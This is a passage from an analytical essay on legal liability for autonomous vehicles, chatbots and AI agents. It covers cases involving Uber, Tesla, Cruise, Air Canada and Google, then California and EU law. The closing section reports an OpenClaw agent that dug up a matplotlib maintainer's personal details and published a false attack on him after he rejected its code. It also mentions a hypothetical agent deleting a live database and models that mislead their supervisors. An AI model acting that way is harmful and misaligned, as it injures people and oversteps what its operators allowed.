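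Vasquez fits the description less clearly, because she had more control than the Air France pilots did. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her training lasted at least three weeks and included practice at anticipating people who cross outside crosswalks. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Company rules forbade phones. She told NTSB investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its logs recorded no such activity. Her lawyers later said instead that she had been reading work messages on a second phone while the show played on the passenger seat.

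The prosecutor was right that Vasquez neglected a real duty, and calling her a moral crumple zone should not imply that she was blameless. Elish's idea is more useful for explaining why so little of the blame reached Uber. The company had set up a system in which Herzberg's life depended on one employee paying attention, and then did little to check that the employee was doing so. Vasquez's guilt does not make either decision reasonable, and a prosecutor who considered only the last few seconds before the crash would never have to examine them.

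### Whether people can supervise automation

The NTSB treated the safety driver's inattention as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the decline in attention that sets in when someone monitors a system that rarely fails. If so, it matters more for Uber's responsibility than a freak event would. Researchers have found automation complacency in air traffic control, simulated industrial plants and aviation accidents. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so improving the automation can make its human supervisor less likely to notice a failure. The NTSB summarized this research as showing that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

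Complacency is only a partial excuse for Vasquez. The stream on her phone began at 9:16, a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not drift after a long, uneventful drive. She may well have learned from 73 uneventful laps that nobody needed to watch, but she still chose to put the show on. Uber could see the danger without academic research, because its own videos had already shown 18 drivers using their phones.

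Supervision can also fail when the person has much longer than two seconds. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms used by governments, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide that oversight. The policies can then make matters worse, because an agency may adopt a faulty algorithm on the false assurance that a person will catch its errors. When the algorithm causes harm, both the agency and the company that sold it can blame that person. The survey covered policies about government decisions, so it doesn't measure how often safety drivers fail, but it suggests that more time alone would not make human oversight reliable.

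Green would make the institution justify the arrangement before using it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm was appropriate for the task and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval. A similar rule for road tests would have required Uber to show that one person could stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. Its record of phone violations would have made that difficult. Lawmakers have mostly kept the simpler requirement of human oversight. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds that keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in US government policy on AI. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

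Uber eventually changed the safety driver's job. It stopped all road tests the day after the crash and restarted them nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber's software no longer waited a second before braking hard. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The driver was still responsible for watching the road, but a lapse of attention was now much less likely to kill anyone.

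### A jury that divided the fault

A civil jury can divide fault between parties, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*, whereas a criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

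In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The compensation figures are Tesla's 33% share of total losses of about $129 million. The punitive damages do not depend on these percentages, because they are meant to punish Tesla for its own conduct.

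The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had left three features out of the car: a limit on where Autopilot could operate, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. The first two would have restricted the use of Autopilot before anything went wrong. The jury could consider the company's decision to sell the system without these controls, so it did not have to decide whether software can be at fault.

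Tesla has appealed, with support from business groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other associations, argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It says that McGee overrode the car's safety features by keeping his foot on the accelerator, and that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. It adds that the missing features were not standard at the time, and that braking for objects outside the lane could have made cars stop for nonexistent hazards. It also argues that companies will add no safety technologies if adding one exposes them to liability for not adding three more. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects mainly to the punitive damages, because the jury held McGee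 primarily responsible.

The point about the accelerator is serious because it makes McGee more than a passive supervisor who looked away. The claim that the jury judged Tesla with hindsight is weaker, at least on driver monitoring. After a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Williston, Florida, in 2016, killing its driver, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, find better ways to detect whether a driver was paying attention. It made that recommendation in 2017, two years before the Key Largo crash. A recommendation does not create a legal duty, but it shows that the risk was specific and known, as a fair finding of fault requires.

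The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's litigation page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the case as pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, so the division of fault could still change. If the verdict stands, it will compensate the victims and warn other manufacturers, but it came more than six years after the crash and could not have stopped a car.

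### Cars with nobody to ticket

Elish notes that Google's self-driving project took a different route from Tesla's. Its engineers decided that relying on a human to take over in the hardest moments was unsafe, so they set out to build a car that never needed one to. The project became Waymo, which now carries passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. This avoids the problem of an inattentive supervisor, but traffic law was written for a human driver, and these cars don't have one.

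In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They could not write a ticket because a California ticket for a moving violation names a driver, who must promise to appear in court, whereas a parking ticket goes to the vehicle's owner. The officers reported the incident to Waymo and let the car go. The car's owner was known, and state law already treated whoever switched on the self-driving system as its operator, but the law provided no form that police could serve on a company. Texas had avoided this problem in 2017 by treating the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic law.

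California closed part of the gap with a law known as AB 1777, which took effect on 1 July 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer, which has to report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the state agency that licenses the cars. Unlike a ticket, the notice carries no fine of its own, and it mainly gives the DMV a record of each company's violations. That record may be more useful than a fine, because Waymo needs the DMV's permission to operate in California, while a few hundred dollars would mean little to a company the size of its owner.

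The same law gives emergency services a limited power to move the cars. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department logged dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in its way, for example by stopping in front of a fire engine or driving into an emergency scene. Because the cars have no driver to direct, officials can now send a manufacturer an electronic message marking out an area, and within two minutes the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Manufacturers must also staff a telephone line for emergency services and fit each car with a two-way voice link. An official at the scene can therefore clear a street without knowing how the software works or waiting for a court. The order applies only to that area during the emergency, so the cars can keep running elsewhere.

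### How California grounded Cruise

The DMV already had a much broader power, which it used in 2023 against Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. On the night of 2 October, a driver in an ordinary car hit a woman in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software had wrongly registered a collision from the side and was programmed to pull over after one, so the taxi set off again with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

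Pulling over is normally a safe way for a driverless car to stop. Regulators call the safe state it is meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", and Arizona, for example, requires empty cars to be able to reach one. Here, trying to reach it caused further injury. A human driver who had just run someone over would probably have stayed where they were and looked under the car.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had meant to rely on the video to inform the officials and had not pointed out the dragging. It concluded that poor internet connections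 had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The firm did not find that staff had intended to deceive the officials, but it criticised an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits with immediate effect. State regulations allow this when a company's cars are unsafe for public operation, when the company has misrepresented safety information, or when there is an unreasonable risk to the public. The DMV did not have to prove a crime, show that the taxi had caused the original collision, identify the employee who had made the mistake, or decide whether software can be responsible for anything.

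The suspension covered two permits, one for carrying the public and one for testing without a driver. Cruise kept a third permit, for testing with a safety driver. Two months earlier, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV had asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise had complied. The DMV could therefore reduce the service, or end it and return the company to supervised testing, without banning it outright.

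The DMV set no end date for the suspension. It said it would not reinstate the permits until Cruise had completed a list of application steps to the department's satisfaction, which left Cruise to show that it was safe to resume. Two days after the order, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states. It later recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to collisions, and its chief executive resigned. The driverless service never returned to California, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

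Cruise also faced a criminal case, which Uber had avoided, though it was over what Cruise had told investigators. In November 2024 the company admitted filing a false report with federal safety officials that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Proving what a company wrote in a report is often easier than proving who was to blame for a decision made by software, and prosecutors can enforce a duty to report accidents fully even when fault for the accident is unclear.

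The DMV could act within weeks because Cruise needed its permission to operate and had identified itself when applying. The company could also halt its entire fleet from a central office. Other agencies also had authority over Cruise, including the state commission that licensed the taxi service and the federal safety regulator, but the DMV could take the driverless cars off California's roads by itself. In Arizona, Uber had not needed to apply for permission before it began testing. The governor ordered Uber to suspend its tests eight days after Herzberg's death in 2018, but Uber had already stopped them. More than a year later, the NTSB criticised the state for still having no proper approval process. Tesla's Autopilot needed no testing permit because McGee was legally the driver.

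Even in California, the cars kept carrying passengers for three weeks after the woman was dragged, partly because the regulator depended on the company to tell it what had happened. Most AI agents don't need a permit, and an official who wanted to stop one might first have to find out who was running it.

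## Air Canada's chatbot and the laws against blaming the AI

A chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer wrong information. The airline was easy to identify as the chatbot's operator and could afford to compensate him, but it argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page stating that Air Canada gave no bereavement discount after travel. Moffatt paid more than C$1,600 for return flights, applied for the reduction within a week and did not get it. An employee later admitted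 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

Moffatt took his claim, without a lawyer, to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which means giving someone wrong information through a lack of reasonable care. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that relying on it cost him money.

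Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is Rivers's reading of the argument, though people often quote it as the airline's own. Air Canada's actual argument went further, since it would also have freed the company from liability for what its human staff told customers.

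Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether from a chatbot or a fixed page. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The case was easier than many later ones will be. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked or what the airline had done to keep it accurate, and didn't produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. A company with records of careful testing would have had a stronger defense. The chatbot also only answered questions, which makes it more natural to treat as part of a website than an agent that logs in to somebody else's computer and changes things there. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

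### Google's summaries in a German court

Google made a fuller defence in Germany and also lost. Its AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes and that appear with search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". The overview described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and linked it to firms with which it had no connection. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). The publisher and its subsidiary complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they filled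 in. Eight days later a similar overview still appeared.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law separates two kinds of responsibility for a harmful statement. Whoever makes the statement is directly liable, while a search engine that only links to other people's pages is indirectly liable and has to act only once someone tells it about an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) ruled that AI Overviews are Google's own statements, which makes Google directly liable for them. The overview in this case gave an answer in its own words, under its own headings, and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google had influence over its algorithms.

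The court also considered how treating overviews like ordinary search results would affect the victims. The publishers could not sue the websites behind the overview, because those sites had never made the false claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would answer for a falsehood that took some checking to expose. Google replied that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if someone could disprove it by looking further, and that the overview carried no warning that it might be unreliable.

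The publishers wanted an order to stop the claims rather than damages, and under the German civil code they could get one without proving that Google had been careless. The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims. If Google violates the order, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, or its managers can be detained. Google argued that an update had already removed the texts, but the court found that Google's algorithms might produce the same claims again. The order let Google keep AI Overviews running, but to comply, Google has to control what its model writes about two companies, which is harder than taking down a page.

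This ruling is preliminary, and Google will appeal, describing the errors as "specific and narrow", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). A Berlin court took the opposite view of AI Overviews on 1 June, in a case that Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* discusses alongside the Munich one. A perfume company had complained that overviews named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that the judges held that Google had no "decisive influence" over the answers and was not presenting them as its own. The summaries in that case seem to have reflected their sources fairly well, and the claim rested on trademark and competition law. The two results are therefore compatible, but the courts still disagree about whether the overviews are Google's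 own statements. Germany's highest civil court may have to settle that disagreement, since Vetrugno notes that it can hear an appeal in a related case from Hamm.

### What a claimant has to prove

Moffatt and the publishers complained about words, but an agent can also cause harm through its actions. When it does, a claimant in the United States has three main ways to hold a person or company liable. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) examines how well each fits AI agents.

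Negligence is the most general of these. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A company can be negligent in selecting the agent that caused the harm, for instance by giving it a job it was known to do unreliably, or in supervising it afterwards. Gabison and Xian think that when an AI agent delegates parts of its task to other agents it chooses, the company that started the first agent is more likely to face a claim about supervision than about selection.

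An agent's autonomy makes both carelessness and foreseeability harder to prove. The claimant has to name a precaution that a careful company would have taken, but the defendant holds most of the evidence. The defendant can answer that it tested the agent, restricted it sensibly and had no warning of what it would do. Supervision may also fail without anyone being careless, because models sometimes mislead the people checking them. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises the larger problem that reasonable care may not eliminate the risk of agents harming outsiders. If so, some people harmed by the agents of careful companies would receive no compensation.

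Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. In the US, the claimant must show that the product was defective in its design, manufacture or warnings, and that the defect caused the harm. This can help claimants considerably, because courts often apply strict liability and do not ask how careful the manufacturer was. For design defects, though, many courts weigh the product's risks against its benefits and consider what safer designs existed, which brings back much of the argument about care.

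The defendant may also deny that it sold a product. Software has features of both a product and a service, and claims over harm caused by a service usually fall under negligence. Gabison and Xian suggest that agents become more like services as they gain autonomy. If courts agree, people harmed by the most autonomous systems could lose the benefit of strict liability. A defect is also hard to define in a system that may respond differently to the same instruction. A single bad decision might come from a design flaw or from a rare error that no available design would have prevented.

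The third route is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. The claimant must prove that the employee committed a wrong and was acting within the job, but not that the employer was careless. If a delivery driver runs someone over on the way to a customer, the employer is liable even if it trained the driver well. A company usually isn't vicariously liable for independent contractors, so courts look at how much control it had over the work.

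In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise companies would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with software that is cheaper and also excuses them from paying for mistakes. The law already does something like this for contracts. Under a Connecticut statute, two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person knew what the agents were agreeing to.

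Extending the rule to accidents is harder. In law, an agent is someone who has agreed to act for another person, called the principal, and a program cannot agree to anything in that sense. Vicarious liability also requires that the employee did something wrong, but a program owes nobody a duty of care. The employee must also have been acting within the job, and this requirement is even harder to apply to a program. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a failing test, and the agent breaks into another company's server to find the answer. If a human programmer did that, a court might excuse the employer because the programmer was acting for his own purposes, and the company could claim the same excuse for software.

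Job applicants sued Workday for discrimination over its software, which screens candidates for employers. A court let the claims proceed on the theory that the screening tool acted as the employers' agent, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Under that theory, Workday could be directly liable, as could the employers that used its tool.

### Risky agents without intentions

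In some areas of law, carelessness is not enough to make someone liable. An American politician who sues over a false story must prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a language model wrote the story and no person read it before publication, perhaps nobody had the required state of mind. Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that such rules could give immunity to anyone who uses AI.

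Ayres and Balkin propose that the law judge AI by objective standards, as it often judges people, instead of looking for a state of mind in the machine. A careless driver is liable for falling short of what a reasonable driver would do, whatever the driver was thinking. Courts can also treat a person who knew that a result was practically certain as having intended it. Under the proposal, the law would presume that an AI program intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. It would hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care, or a higher one where the work calls for it. An AI system that manages a client's money, for example, would have to meet the same high standard as a human adviser. In general, they argue, nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

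They argue that legal tests of a speaker's actual state of mind exist to protect human liberty. People who fear a lawsuit over an honest mistake may keep quiet about things the public ought to hear. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be scared into silence. The Munich court reasoned similarly. It gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an opinion written by an algorithm expresses nobody's conviction.

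The weakness of this argument is that plaintiffs sue the company rather than the program, and companies do respond to fear of lawsuits. A newspaper that used a model to draft stories about politicians would be liable for carelessness, while a rival with human reporters would be protected unless they lied or were reckless. Newspapers might then avoid a useful tool, or avoid writing about politicians. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not excuse a malicious human speaker just because readers might want to hear him. That reply works for lies but is less convincing for honest mistakes.

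The proposal also leaves open whose behaviour the objective standard should measure. It could compare the agent's act with what a careful human would have done in its place, or it could measure the company's care in building and supervising the agent. The two tests give different results when a careful company's agent does something no careful person would do. If an employee had done it, the company would have to pay under vicarious liability. When discussing false statements by language models, Ayres and Balkin hold designers liable only for negligence in designing or training the model, so a careful company would not be liable. But the principle that replacing a human with an AI should not reduce anyone's duties seems to require that the company pay.

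Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, consider intention in light of later evidence that agents can pursue a goal persistently and form strategies nobody gave them. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The court would then attribute that conduct to people. Gervais and Nay argue that this would achieve the practical aims of legal personality for AI without granting it.

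### California bars one defence

California has rejected Air Canada's argument by statute. The governor signed Assembly Bill 316 on 13 October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant in a civil case who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

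The statute is short, and most of the rest of it preserves other arguments. A defendant may still offer:

- evidence about causation, for example that the data was already corrupt before the agent touched it;
- evidence about foreseeability, for example that no one in the field had seen an agent behave this way;
- any other affirmative defence, meaning a reason why the claim should fail even if its facts are true, such as that the claimant sued too late;
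- evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault.

Amendments in September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on these defences and evidence, according to the California Legislature's analysis (2025). California law already made people responsible for harm caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property, according to the same analysis. AB 316 creates no new claim, and a claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

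The foreseeability exception makes the law narrower than it first looks. A company may not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it may argue that no reasonable company could have expected what the agent did. A capable lawyer could usually turn the first argument into the second. Evidence can at least defeat the second, since earlier incidents, test results and published research all bear on what a company ought to have expected. The rule on shared fault may matter more, because it refers to other persons and entities. This suggests that a jury could divide the blame between a developer and a user, as the jury in the Tesla case did, but could not assign a share to the software and leave that share of the damages unpaid.

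### Europe treats software as a product

The European Union has gone further by changing what some claimants must prove. Its new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), imposes strict liability on manufacturers and defines software as a product. It covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The law's explanatory recitals, in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), add that software includes AI systems and software that customers reach through the cloud. This largely settles, for Europe, the American argument over whether software is a product or a service. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product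 is liable for its defects.

A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. Ordinary claimants cannot inspect a model, so the directive helps them with the evidence in two ways.

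One is that the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The other is a set of presumptions that apply even when the manufacturer cooperates. The court presumes a defect if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer may try to disprove any of these presumptions.

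A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It generally cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was software, or a missing safety update, still within its control. It cannot use its contract to exclude liability to the injured person. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue its importer or representative in the EU, which partly addresses the problem of finding a defendant.

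The directive's main limits are on who can claim and for what. Only natural persons count as injured persons, so a company cannot claim for its own losses.

| Loss to a natural person | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property with private or mixed use | Yes |
| Damage to property used only for work | No |
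| Destroyed or corrupted private data | Yes, including the cost of restoring it |
| Destroyed or corrupted data used for work, even in part | No |
| Purely financial loss, privacy violations or discrimination, by themselves | No |

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped claimants who had to prove fault by giving them access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. Both companies and individuals could have used it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each member state's ordinary law.

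### When an agent deletes a firm's database

In a hypothetical case, a six-person company that sells bicycle parts online subscribes to a coding agent from a software vendor, which runs the agent on a separate developer's model. An employee asks the agent to remove some old test data. The agent instead deletes the live customer database and its only backup, and the company loses three weeks of orders.

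The EU directive gives the company nothing, however defective the agent was, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes data for professional use. Even if the owner ran the business in her own name, that exclusion would defeat her claim. If the agent had deleted family photographs from her home computer, she could claim the cost of recovering them, unless she had a free backup. According to the recitals, the exclusion of professional data is meant to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits. It also rules out claims for a large part of the damage that coding agents are likely to do.

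In California the company could sue the vendor for negligence. Its best argument would be that the vendor's harness, the software that gives the model its tools and permissions, let the agent delete live data without the approval a careful vendor would have required. The company could support this with reports of similar deletions by other agents. AB 316 would stop the vendor from replying that the agent had made its own decision. The vendor could still reply that the employee's instruction was unclear, and that the company had given the agent full access to the database and kept its only backup where the agent could reach it. A court might reduce the damages for that, perhaps by a lot.

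A claim against the model's developer would be weaker, because the developer could say that it had not chosen the permissions and could not have known what the vendor would connect to its model. Gabison and Xian observe that AI providers are reluctant to accept risks that depend on how others deploy their systems, and they expect companies to divide such risks by contract. The bicycle company's greatest obstacle may be its contract with the vendor. The terms probably limit the vendor's liability to something like a few months' fees, and American courts often leave purely financial losses between businesses to their contract. The law firm that PYMNTS cites notes that courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer by a party that controlled the agent, and that such terms do not bind consumers or regulators. But the bicycle company is neither, and it accepted the terms.

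Vicarious liability would not help either, because the agent was working for the company itself, so its principal, if it has one, is the victim. The doctrine would be more useful to a customer who sued the company over a lost order. It would also help the company if an outside IT contractor had deployed the agent while maintaining the database. The contractor would have the same reason to pay as if its own technician had deleted the data, and the company would not need to show that the contractor chose or supervised the agent badly. Whether the company gets paid may therefore depend less on what the agent did than on whose account it was running under.

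### Lawsuits or new rules

In the autumn of 2026 these gaps became part of a national argument in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This view is attractive because companies know more about their systems than regulators do. If companies have to pay for harm, they can look for the cheapest way to prevent it without waiting for a regulator to prescribe one.

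That works only if somebody is liable. According to Stanciuc, the Houston law professor Gabriel Weil fears that an agent might commit acts that would be criminal for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main federal hacking law, for example, requires proof of intent. It is also unclear whether a court would blame the developer of a model or the business that used it. Until courts decide enough cases, a company cannot tell how much its agents' mistakes will cost it, so the incentive Bessent relies on is weak.

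Two proposals in Congress would change the law on this point. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so a careful developer would still not be liable. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That would cover the cases that worry Hawthorne, but it might also make a developer pay for a customer's carelessness unless it let the developer recover some of the money. Both proposals are new rules that would work through lawsuits, so the disagreement is partly about what a claimant should have to prove, which the administration's preference for lawsuits does not settle.

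As well as relying on lawsuits, the administration has told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. The instruction came on 9 October from the White House's new Super Intelligence Force. Such reports would also help claimants, who cannot sue over an agent's behaviour if they never learn of it.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have looked for a model in medieval English law on animals. According to *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held accountable for them. A city's chatbot that gives bad legal advice is like a small pet dog, whose owner pays for the occasional bite. An AI system that ranks emergency patients is like a dangerous dog, which needs stricter rules but still has an owner. Open models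 that thousands of people copy and modify are like foxes, which people mostly tolerated. Dangerous systems that no identifiable person controls are like wolves, which medieval communities killed because there was no owner who could be made to pay.

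## The agent that attacked a software maintainer and had no known owner

In February 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Nobody knew who was running the agent, whereas people knew which company to approach when software run by Air Canada or Cruise caused harm. The agent kept working for days after the attack.

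### A rejected contribution

The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that anyone can install on their own computer or a rented server. It is a harness that connects a language model of the user's choice to tools, stored memory, messaging and a scheduler. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) explain that OpenClaw gives the model a set of text files at every turn that tell it who it is and how to behave. One file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions. By default, OpenClaw also prompts the model every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing, so an agent can keep working while its owner is away.

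Shambaugh recounts the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts. An account named crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and spent longer describing it than he would have spent making it. He left it undone because the project reserves easy tasks for new programmers to learn on, and this one was labeled "Good first issue", as Willison (2026) noted. Matplotlib also requires a human who understands the code to take responsibility for each contribution, because poor AI-written code had been taking up its volunteers' time. The account belonged to an agent, so Shambaugh rejected the change.

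The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, dated 11 February and titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, and used them to accuse him of hypocrisy. It claimed he had rejected the code because he was afraid AI would make him worthless, and it made up some details in the post. It then linked to the post under the closed request. It later apologised, and went on sending code to other projects.

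The agent called itself MJ Rathbun, "a scientific coding specialist". A reader of Shambaugh's blog pointed out that Mary Jane Rathbun was a real zoologist, who died in 1943 and specialised in crustaceans, which are a running theme among OpenClaw users. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as an identity that could pass for human, and trace it partly to OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, in which the agent is told "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an agent, and in the attack it complained of prejudice against AI agents, but the name gave no clue to the person behind it.

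Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then ran a story with quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the story and admitted the mistake, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working, because more than 1,300 commenters knew who to be angry with and the site needed to win back its readers' trust. The agent had also published false statements about him, but it had no editor he could complain to.

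### What the operator said

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reproduces much of the statement. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had given it its own accounts and a virtual machine separate from their personal files. They had also switched it between models from several providers, so no one company saw everything it did.

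The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, blog often and set its own reminders for almost everything. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it was published, and that afterwards they told the agent only to "act more professional". They did not explain why they had left it running for six days.

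The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The file contained no instruction to attack anyone. The operator didn't know when some of these lines were added, so the agent may have added them itself.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. GitHub's records show activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack came about eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running throughout, but the operator could have sent it a message at any time. The operator's statement is also hard to check, because the operator is anonymous and has a reason to play down their own part.

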